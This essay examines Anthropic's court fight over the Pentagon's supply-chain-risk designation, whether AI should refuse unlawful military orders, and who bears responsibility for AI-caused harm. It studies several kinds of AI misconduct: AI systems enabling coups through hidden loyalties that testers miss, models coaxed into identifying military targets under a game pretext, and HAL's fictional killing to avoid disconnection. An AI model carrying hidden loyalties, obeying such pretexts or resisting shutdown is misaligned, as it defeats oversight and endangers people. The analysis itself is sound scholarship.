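The other piece of evidence was a conversation in which, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael said this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. The D.C. Circuit described the episode as a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael named no step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

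Neither incident involved Claude Gov refusing a military task. The majority didn't require a refusal, because it asked only whether the Department's worry was reasonable and gave officials extra deference on national security. That standard has some merit, since a commander shouldn't have to wait for a missile defence to fail before replacing it. But the Department already tested each version of Claude before deploying it, and Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a problem.

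### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". It comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean a similar kind of act. In her view, the law covers subversive acts that a supplier carries out deliberately and deceptively, whereas Anthropic had told the Department exactly what its limits were.

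The wording alone doesn't settle this. "Maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, so Congress may have deliberately left motive out of the others. But "otherwise" normally links a general word to the examples before it, and Henderson also found support in the law's legislative history.

Her strongest point is that the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a supplier that can enforce limits the Department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Since she found that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't reach the First Amendment question.

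### Where the two courts conflict

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
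| Notice | Anthropic should have had it in advance | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The exclusion stands |

Both readings of "supply-chain risk" can be right because the statutes use different words. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

The courts disagree about why the government acted. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department still gave it a contract in 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only when he finally rejected the contract term. Lin noted that over the same months the Department had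 tolerated Amodei's objections in private, then punished the company the day after he explained them to the public.

The timing doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because Amodei's final refusal and his public statement were the same event. The measures are better evidence. A customer unhappy with a contract might well remove the product from its own systems, but it has no commercial reason to stop a caterer from using Claude or to order every civilian agency to give it up. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is therefore plausible for the exclusion it reviewed, but Lin's is much more convincing for the wider bans, which only she reviewed.

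Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagree about notice. Lin found nothing urgent enough to justify acting first and hearing Anthropic later. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit held that urgency did justify the delay. It added that any breach of the 2018 law's notice rules was harmless, because the Department sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June.

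### What remains in force

On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that the decision conflicts with the court's own precedents on notice and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The government's claim is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover any supplier that trains a model. The court had not announced a decision by 18 November.

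Meanwhile, both rulings apply. Lin's injunction is now permanent, but contractors still have to comply with the exclusion under the 2018 law, according to the National Law Review. The Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. It can't forbid those contractors to use Claude for other customers, and the 2018 designation doesn't require civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

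The exclusion's scope is less clear in practice. Steptoe notes that the Department has not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Department has also suggested that contractors may not use Anthropic's products on certain systems, even for work outside any government contract. Steptoe thinks this may go beyond what the law allows. A contractor that uses Claude should get written instructions from its contracting officer about which systems the exclusion covers.

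### Whether a supplier's limit is a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind the insult is that a software company should not be able to stop an operation that the law allows and the responsible officials order. Unlike Amodei, the president and Congress are elected, and they control the armed forces and answer for what the forces do.

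Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from 149 former judges and one from employees of OpenAI and Google. The only outside brief for the Department came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders can't plan around a product that might be withheld.

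Amodei agrees that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claims only that a company may choose what to sell, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The commentator Zvi makes the same distinction in *AI #158*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, where he writes that the Department remains free to do whatever the law allows, just not with Anthropic's technology.

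The Department's best reply is that Anthropic sold it a product and kept a say over how the military could use it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An officer responding to an incoming missile would not have time to wait for the company's approval.

The worry that a supplier could veto military action is stronger when a limit is trained into the model than when it is only written into a contract. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or switch Claude off, so a commander who broke the contract in an emergency would have faced a dispute afterwards but would not have lost access to Claude. A trained refusal is much closer to a veto, because it takes effect immediately and the commander can't overrule it. This is the best argument for the D.C.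 Circuit's concern with training, even though the two limits in dispute were contractual.

Anthropic's supporters also argue that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, and The UnPopulist describes the company as doing Congress's job. Under current law, for example, the government's lawyers could approve the project to profile a whole city, but that doesn't show that voters would approve it.

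The Department can reply that Congress should then change the law. A company's rule is a poor substitute for a law, because the company can drop it at any time and it binds only that company's customers. Three rivals accepted broader terms, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Department of any lawful use. But this reply also weakens the accusation that Anthropic held a veto, since one supplier among several can't dictate policy. The accusation would be much more serious if every capable supplier refused the same use. A few executives would then be deciding what the armed forces could do, and the government would have a stronger reason to build its own model or to ask Congress for clear powers to compel a supplier.

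The democratic objection doesn't apply equally to Anthropic's two limits. The limit on autonomous weapons rested mainly on reliability, which engineers can test. Anthropic knows Claude better than the Department does, but the Department can run its own trials, and if a later model passes them, the main reason for the limit disappears. The limit on surveillance rested partly on a judgement about how much the state should know about its citizens, which an AI company has no special authority to make. But surveillance is also where outside limits are most needed, because secret profiling is hard to challenge in court or at an election.

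A supplier that wants to keep such a limit should state it before the sale and put it in the contract, so the buyer can plan for it. It should also agree how long it will keep supplying the model if the two sides end up in a dispute. The government can then decide whether the model is worth having on those terms. Anthropic had disclosed its limits and offered an orderly exit, and Lin's injunction expressly left the Department free to change suppliers by lawful means. Changing suppliers would have ended the argument over who decides how the Department itself uses Claude, without a designation.

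## Deciding who may override a constraint, and which orders a system should refuse

Whichever supplier a government chooses, it must decide which of its people may override a constraint, and whether the system should refuse some orders no matter who gives them. Armed forces long ago settled a similar question for soldiers, who must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly criminal ones.

### The rule for soldiers

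American military law can punish soldiers for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying a clearly illegal one, as The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) explains. A soldier who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior officer can get five years in prison, or the death penalty in wartime. Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful, and those who disobey take the risk of being wrong. The presumption doesn't cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives orders to fire on shipwrecked people or kill defenceless captives as examples of clearly illegal orders.

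A sincere belief that an order is illegal doesn't excuse disobedience. One American soldier refused an order to wear United Nations insignia because he thought it was unlawful, and he lost his appeal in 2001. Soldiers have a duty to disobey only when an order is so obviously criminal that nobody could rationally doubt it.

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can raise the limited defence of superior orders. The act is still unlawful, but the soldier is excused only if he didn't know the order was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense wouldn't have known either. Lieutenant William Calley tried this defence after a court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968. According to War on the Rocks, the appeal court held that an order to kill people who couldn't defend themselves was "palpably illegal", however ignorant Calley was. One judge in *United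 States v. Calley* preferred a more lenient test, under which the defence fails only if the illegality is obvious even to the "commonest understanding".

International law reached a similar position after a long argument. The Nuremberg tribunal started a school of thought that allows no defence of superior orders, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is a compromise that excuses a subordinate who had a legal duty to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, as long as the order wasn't "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The court has hardly tested the rule. Its first discussion of the defence took up three pages of an 822-page judgment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

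Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, describes two ways an order can lead a subordinate to commit a crime. It can guide the subordinate, who assumes that the superior knows the facts and the law, or it can coerce the subordinate. An order can't coerce an AI system, which can't fear a court-martial, but it can still guide one into wrongdoing because the system often has only the information its user provides.

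The law encourages soldiers to obey in doubtful cases. A private may have seconds to decide, little legal training and a view of one street. A language model can search a whole legal manual in that time, but it may know even less than the private about what is happening in the street. Designers of a system meant to refuse unlawful orders therefore can't simply copy the threshold for refusal that applies to soldiers.

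### What disappears when nobody can refuse

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. At My Lai, many soldiers obeyed orders to kill civilians, but some refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them.

A large crime usually needs many people, and any of them may object. Suppose an operation needs 20 people and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Soldiers influence each other, so the true figure could be much lower. But 20 copies of one model, given the same order and information, are likely to make the same choice, and if the model never refuses, the chance of a refusal falls to zero.

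People also have reasons to obey the law that a machine lacks, such as fear of prison, concern for their reputation and their own morals, and lawmakers have relied on these reasons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* quotes the argument that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumed that those people would be bound by the law themselves. A government that replaces an official with a system that always follows orders loses that check, even if no rules change.

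### Arkin's governor and its override

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, worked out in detail how a machine might refuse an attack and how people might overrule it. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of an armed robot that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. It uses two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations specify which targets the mission requires the robot to attack. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor goes through four checks:

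1. Is the identification of the target certain enough? If not, the robot doesn't fire.
2. Does any prohibition apply, such as the one on attacking near cultural property? If so, the robot doesn't fire.
3. Does at least one obligation apply? If none does, the robot doesn't fire, even though the attack would be lawful.
4. Which weapon and firing position would destroy the target with the least harm to others? If even the best option would do too much harm, the robot doesn't fire.

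The default is therefore to hold fire. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a second component, the "responsibility advisor", for the people in charge. Before a mission, it requires the operator to read and accept each obligation separately, review any prohibitions that have changed since his training, and type his name to accept responsibility.

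During the mission, the operator can stop an attack immediately, without anyone else's approval. Arkin compared this control to "a big red button" in Communications of the ACM. To make the robot fire after the governor has refused, two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must each enter a code. The screen lists every prohibition that the attack would break, with the reasons, and the operator ticks each one off. The system then logs the override and reports it to higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities.

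The difference between the two controls makes sense for most attacks, because a wrongly cancelled attack can often take place later, while a wrongly completed one can't be undone. The operator's immediate superior is a less sensible choice for the second person, because that superior may well have given the order, and the second key would then add no independent check. An officer or lawyer outside that chain of command would be a better choice.

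The override also combines two different decisions. The governor may be using wrong information, such as an old map showing a cemetery that no longer exists, in which case correcting it is proper. Or the governor may be right, and the commander wants to break the law anyway. Arkin and his co-authors allow for this in extreme cases, citing the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that a leader who faces "imminent catastrophe" may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. But the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for catastrophes, so if two officers turned their keys to allow such an attack, both would be suspects. Arkin and his co-authors suggest that it may be wise to omit this override.

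The logic table is also dangerous because the override reverses whatever the governor has decided, turning "fire" into "don't fire" and vice versa. An operator might reverse a decision to fire, and a second later the governor might detect a civilian and block the attack as well. Taken literally, the table would then permit the attack, because the override would reverse the governor's block. Separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack would avoid this.

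There is little evidence that the advisor helps. In the published trial, an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, one based on a real gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery in 2006. The software correctly displayed both the obligation to attack the fighters and the prohibition on attacking them there. The trial didn't measure whether the advisor improves officers' decisions.

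The tick-boxes also depend on a written list of prohibitions. A language model's trained refusals have no such list, so an agency that wanted Arkin's kind of override would have to put the rules in separate software around the model.

### Law-following AI

Newer proposals rely on the model's own ability to read the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. An agent should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For instance, if an official tells it to find out who leaked a document, it may search the office's own records but not break into a journalist's email.

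The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It would place legal duties directly on these agents, including duties under core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and require developers to design them to comply. The proposal's term for the alternative is "AI henchmen", which O'Keefe described in an interview with Lawfare as perfectly loyal agents willing to break the law for the person they serve.

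O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, consider AI that refuses illegal orders most urgent for governments, because suing or prosecuting officials afterwards works badly. They list legal immunity and the prospect of a pardon among the reasons. Societies therefore try to prevent official crimes with oaths, court injunctions and rules that require several people to agree. An AI system that refuses illegal orders would be another such safeguard.

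The law also has advantages over a company's ethical principles as a source of limits. Legislatures enact it, anyone can look up most of it, and courts can settle disputes about it. These advantages partly answer the complaint that Anthropic was imposing its private views on the Department of Defense. But a law-following system would refuse fewer orders than some critics of military AI want. It would refuse to help bomb a market to frighten villagers, but if it followed the government's reading of the law, it would profile a whole city from purchased phone data.

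### Whether obedient systems make coups easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same concern to the seizure of power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of the Moscow coup, which collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of those troops and always obeyed, a few people at the top could act without persuading anyone.

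The three researchers describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly deploy systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist. The researchers recommend, among other measures, that AI systems refuse to help with coups and that auditors look for hidden loyalties.

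The danger depends on how much of a state's force operates without people. A model that summarises phone calls can't occupy a parliament, and today's armies still need large numbers of soldiers, who can refuse orders. But a government might replace people gradually, and each step could look like an efficiency measure. So for each new system, an approver can ask whose cooperation it makes unnecessary, and whether any of those people could have stopped a crime.

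A duty to follow the law would stop an AI system from helping with some steps towards a coup but not others. US law makes it a crime for an officer to station armed troops at a polling place unless they are needed to repel armed enemies, so a system could recognise that order as unlawful fairly easily. The Insurrection Act, however, lets a president use the armed forces against a rebellion "as he considers necessary". A president planning to stay in power illegally could start with orders that look lawful under it. Once a coup is under way, both sides may claim to be the legitimate government, so a system that refuses to help with coups might refuse to help the elected government defend itself.

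### Objections to letting a system refuse

Some critics doubt that a model can judge the law well enough. Models' knowledge of the law is becoming less of a concern, though. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Judgement is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether expected civilian deaths are "excessive", and US military courts have declined to rule on whether a president's overseas deployments were lawful. A system designed to predict court decisions would have little basis for its predictions in such cases.

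Even clear laws can be hard to apply to machines. Many crimes depend on what a person intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts like intent don't transfer easily to AI systems. A rule against firing on people who have surrendered is therefore easier to apply to a machine than a rule against murder. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI also warned against perfect obedience to the law, since people dislike strict enforcement even of laws they support. For example, patients would die if a military ambulance refused to exceed the speed limit.

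For a model judging an order, missing facts are a more serious problem than a lack of legal skill. Unlike an exam question, an order usually doesn't include the relevant facts. The Law of War Manual limits a soldier's duty to refuse when he isn't competent to judge whether an order breaks the rules, and a model that sees one message out of hundreds is often in that position.

An enemy could exploit the system's caution by giving it false information. Fighters who know that a drone won't attack a school could paint "school" on the roof of an ammunition store. This trick works on people too, but they may respond differently from one another, whereas the same trick could stop every copy of a model at once. Users can deceive a model into complying just as easily. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports on a study by the testing company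 Vals AI, in which about half of commercial models identified military targets immediately when asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game.

The last objection is that a trained refusal puts the supplier's reading of the law above the commander's, which again raises the worry about a private veto. Even a developer with no agenda has to choose whether the model should follow a statute's exact words or its purpose. This is a good reason to keep the list of refusals short. The government could write the list, limit it to orders that nearly all military lawyers would call criminal, and have the supplier train the model to match. Refusals would then be based on rules that the commander's own government had approved.

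### One order, four designs

Suppose an AI system flies an armed drone that has just sunk a boat carrying weapons. Two men are holding on to the wreckage, and the commander orders a second strike. If the men are helpless, the order is clearly illegal. But shipwrecked people lose their protection if they keep fighting, and the drone's video is too blurred to show whether these two are firing rifles at a patrol boat.

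| Design | If the men are helpless | If they are firing |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | Kills them unlawfully | Stops the shooting |
| Comply and record | Kills them unlawfully but leaves evidence | Stops the shooting and leaves evidence |
| Require a second authoriser | Depends on the second officer | Stops the shooting after a delay, if the officer agrees |
| Refuse if clearly unlawful | Spares them | May wrongly refuse while the patrol boat is under fire |

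A system that always complies works well only under commanders who never give a criminal order. The fault may go unnoticed in use because there are no refusals or complaints. Testers can find it beforehand by giving the system paired lawful and unlawful orders, as with the analyst's model. If it carries out both kinds equally often, it has no safeguard of its own to protect the men in the water.

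Recording the order can deter a commander who expects someone to read the record, and it can help an honest commander show that he knew about the rifles. But it can't save the two men, and it wouldn't deter people who are seizing power and expect to control the investigators. A log full of doubtful strikes that nobody has investigated would show that this design has failed.

Requiring a second officer's approval can stop a commander who is angry or mistaken. The check fails if the second officer is afraid of the commander, sees only the same blurred video or has no time to look at it. An officer who has approved all 500 requests received, in about four seconds each, probably isn't checking them. Supervisors can test this by mixing obviously unlawful practice orders into a training exercise and counting how many the officer approves.

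The system that refuses clearly unlawful orders protects the men even if every officer present wants them dead. But it can make two kinds of mistake. It may refuse a lawful strike because it can't see the rifles, or it may carry out an unlawful one because the commander described the target as floating ammunition. The first mistake is much easier to discover because the commander will complain, while the second may go unreported. Reviewers who rely only on complaints will think the system is more cautious than it is, so they should examine a sample of the strikes it carried out as well as those it refused.

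For the drone, a combination of designs would work better than any single one. The system could refuse and explain that the men appear to be unarmed. An officer outside the commander's chain of command could correct that assessment after speaking to the patrol boat, but couldn't authorise a strike on men he knew to be helpless. The system would send a record of the exchange to lawyers elsewhere. A commander who still wanted the strike would have to order a human crew to carry it out, and the crew would have their own duty to refuse.

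Other uses need different arrangements. A captain's decision to switch on a ship's missile defences has to replace a second officer's approval, and the captain needs a button that stops them. An analyst who wants a summary of an intercepted call could override a mistaken refusal herself, with the override logged, because she can check the summary against the transcript before anyone acts on it.

Anyone who can retrain or replace the model can get around all these arrangements without using an override. Arkin's design partly addresses this by requiring two keys to change any prohibition that comes from the laws of war. A government that uses a language model needs the same rule for new versions of the model, and neither key should belong to the commander whose orders the model might refuse.

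## Assigning responsibility for harm

Suppose a defence ministry asks a supplier to make an analyst's model refuse less often. The altered model summarises calls about violence that it used to refuse, but it sometimes fills gaps in a transcript with invented details. One summary gives an address for two men planning an attack, although neither man mentioned one. The analyst forwards the summary, her commander bombs the house at that address, and a family of four dies.

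The analyst and the commander believed the summary. The supplier did what the ministry had asked, and the official who approved the model had never heard of models inventing addresses. Each of them can blame someone else. Moral blame, criminal punishment and a duty to pay compensation also have different conditions, so a state can pay the family's relatives without anyone going to prison.

### The responsibility gap

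Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for certain harms that machines cause. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
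2. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody writes it line by line. Its makers and users therefore can't always predict or control it.
3. When the machine does something they couldn't predict or control, it is unfair to hold them responsible.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. For some harms, then, nobody is responsible.
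6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for wrongful deaths, so it is wrong to use weapons that leave this gap.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too young to carry the blame.

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3. People can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the exact accident. The supplier could have known that the model sometimes invents addresses, even though it couldn't have predicted this one. An official who approves the model after reading that this happens in 1 out of 100 summaries has accepted that risk on other people's behalf.

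The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger when the kind of failure is new. Few developers foresaw emergent misalignment before 2025, but a supplier that now fine-tunes a model without testing for it can't easily claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. The gap shrinks as researchers learn more, if the people who alter and approve models keep up with their findings.

### Whether the machine could be to blame

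Sparrow rules out blaming the machine. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, takes the possibility more seriously, using HAL as his example.

Murder requires a guilty mind, but purposes and beliefs are enough to meet that legal requirement, even if the killer feels nothing. Dennett thinks that even Deep Blue, the computer that won a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, had simple versions of both. In his view, Deep Blue still couldn't be morally responsible, because it lacked the beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires that a responsible agent needs. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to have these, since it remarks that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

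Dennett then considers excuses that a human defendant might offer. HAL may have suffered something like an emotional breakdown, or it may have acted in self-defence because it thought disconnection would end its existence. Dennett adds that HAL's trainers might deserve some blame for not explaining that the astronauts could switch it back on.

Of the excuses Dennett considers, brainwashing is the most relevant to altered models. He asks whether the agent can still be "moved by reasons" after its training. A model trained to answer every request has become less responsive to one important kind of reason, namely that the request is wrong. So even if a language model could be blamed, much of the blame would belong to the people who retrained it. The issue is mostly theoretical for now. David Stork, who edited the book in which Dennett's essay first appeared, expects that for quite some time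 the guilty mind that matters will belong to a person using AI.

### Control, command and the state

There are three common replies to the responsibility gap, and they reject different parts of the argument.

Supporters of *meaningful human control* want to ensure that step 2 is never true of a weapon. *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* notes that countries have discussed the idea at length in UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more exact conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The model that invented an address fails both conditions if nobody involved knew of the fault. Approvers can therefore use this reply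 to decide what to arrange before a deployment, but it doesn't identify who is responsible after a deployment that lacked such control.

*Command responsibility* is hard to apply to harm caused by an AI model, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a model can't commit one. Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Lawyers would more naturally treat a commander who used a model as someone who used a tool, and examine his own decision to bomb.

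That decision may not have been criminal, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who honestly mistakes a family home for a meeting place usually hasn't committed one, even if he was careless. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, concerns such mistakes in targeting. This accountability gap is older than AI, since a pilot with an outdated map can make the same mistake. However, a commander who has already heard about three invented addresses and keeps bombing based on unchecked summaries has a much weaker claim to an honest mistake.

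*State responsibility* does not depend on finding a guilty person. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires a state that breaks the rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. A malfunction in the state's equipment isn't a general excuse. This could provide compensation for the family's deaths, but it would not identify or punish anyone, and another government would normally have to bring the claim. It answers step 5 only for people who think a state's responsibility is enough.

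### The nearest human

In practice, the usual problem may be that the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The automatic safety systems started, but a relief valve jammed open and the water drained away. Other valves had been closed by mistake since a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of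 the uranium in the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but they did so because their instruments gave misleading readings. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known about the pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

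A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

An inquiry into the bombed house could easily treat the analyst the same way, because she had the transcript and didn't compare it with the summary. But if she had only 90 seconds for each call, and nobody had told her that the new version produced false addresses, other people had made the decisions that mattered. In that case, a rule that "a human checks every summary" would have done more to protect the ministry from blame than to protect the family from the bombing.

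Some operators deserve at least part of the blame they receive. An analyst who had an hour, a warning and permission to hold back a summary would deserve much of it. An inquiry should ask what each person knew, how much time they had and whether they could have stopped the process.

### When the government ordered the dangerous feature

Courts have already had to decide who pays when a military product lacks a safety feature because officials wanted it that way. In the leading American case, a US Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during training in April 1983. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000 against the manufacturer, but an appeals court reversed the award.

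In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices agreed that a supplier of military equipment can escape liability for a dangerous design. It has to meet three conditions:

- *Specification.* The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
- *Conformity.* The equipment matched them.
- *Warning.* The supplier told the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

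The justices reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that officials should make this choice without juries second-guessing it. Suppliers that had to pay for the government's choices would also raise their prices. The specification and conformity conditions limit the defence to features an official considered. The warning condition removes a supplier's incentive to keep quiet about a risk to save the contract.

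Two of the Supreme Court's examples show where the protection stops. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the manufacturer gets no protection, because the government has no particular interest in which way the hatches open. A company that makes an air conditioner for the government also gets no protection if the contract specifies only the cooling capacity, because it can meet the contract and still include whatever safety features state law requires.

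In April 2026, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that the contractor defence is narrow and protects contractors only when the government directed them "to do the very thing" the victim is suing over.

### Whether "refuse less" is precise enough

In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at the firm Baker Donelson, argue that all three conditions are harder to meet for AI than for ordinary equipment. Specifications for AI usually describe what a system should achieve and include little about how it should work.

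In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025) describes a similar problem that has already arisen with the US Army's mixed-reality headset, the subject of a contract worth up to $21.88 billion. The Army's only test of the headset was whether soldiers accepted it, but auditors found in 2022 that the product description included no way to measure acceptance. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that the defence would apply to a product specified so loosely.

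"Refuse less" is looser still, because it doesn't say which refusals to remove. The ministry would have chosen the cooling capacity and left the supplier to design the machine. Other requests come closer to the escape hatch:

| What the government asks for | Closest example in *Boyle* | Likely effect on the supplier's defence |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimal refusal rates" | Air conditioner | Fails, because the supplier chose which refusals to remove |
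| The ordinary commercial model, for "any lawful use" | Stock helicopter | Fails, because permission to use a product isn't a design |
| Switching off one named filter | Escape hatch | Could succeed for harm that the filter would have prevented |
| No refusal to summarise a transcript merely because it describes violence, with approved training examples and tests | Between the air conditioner and the hatch | Could succeed for harm from answering such requests, but probably not for unrelated side effects |

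A precise request might still not protect the supplier of the analyst's model, as the last row shows. The ministry asked for summaries of violent calls. It didn't ask for invented addresses, and no official considered that possibility. The supplier would need to show that an official knew the new training might make the model invent details and approved it anyway.

Filters fit the *Boyle* conditions better than trained behaviour does, because an official can name a filter, see what it blocks and order its removal. Google's agreement lets the government ask for a particular filter to be switched off, and a written request to do so would be good evidence that the government made the choice.

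### Conformity and warning

A helicopter either matches its drawings or doesn't. As Koesters and Lemons put it, a model's conformity is "probabilistic rather than binary".

Suppose the contract requires the altered model to refuse at least 99 per cent of clearly unlawful requests in an agreed test. It refuses 994 out of 1,000 and passes. A month later it helps a user with an unlawful request, and someone dies. The supplier can argue that the model conformed, since the ministry had accepted up to 10 failures in 1,000. The victim's family can reply that the specification required a refusal and the model didn't refuse, so this copy was defective, like a helicopter with a missing bolt. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have had to decide whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects. The supplier's position is stronger if a named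 official accepted the failure rate in writing, because the official has then made the kind of trade-off that the defence exists to protect.

The supplier also has to prove, for instance with a hash, that the model in use is the one that passed.

Warnings matter more for AI than for helicopters because the supplier usually knows much more than the customer about how its model fails. Officials already know that language models make mistakes, so repeating this in the manual adds nothing. The supplier would help them far more by reporting that the altered model invented an address in three out of 200 test summaries, while the original invented none.

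However, the warning condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a supplier that runs fewer tests has fewer dangers to report. The Supreme Court worried about suppliers that hide what they know, but a supplier can also avoid finding out. A ministry can prevent this by writing the tests into the contract and requiring all the results. Secrecy within the company can also keep a warning from reaching the buyer. At Hyper Base, US Robots never told its chief robopsychologist about the modified robots, so the company couldn't pass on the warning she would have given.

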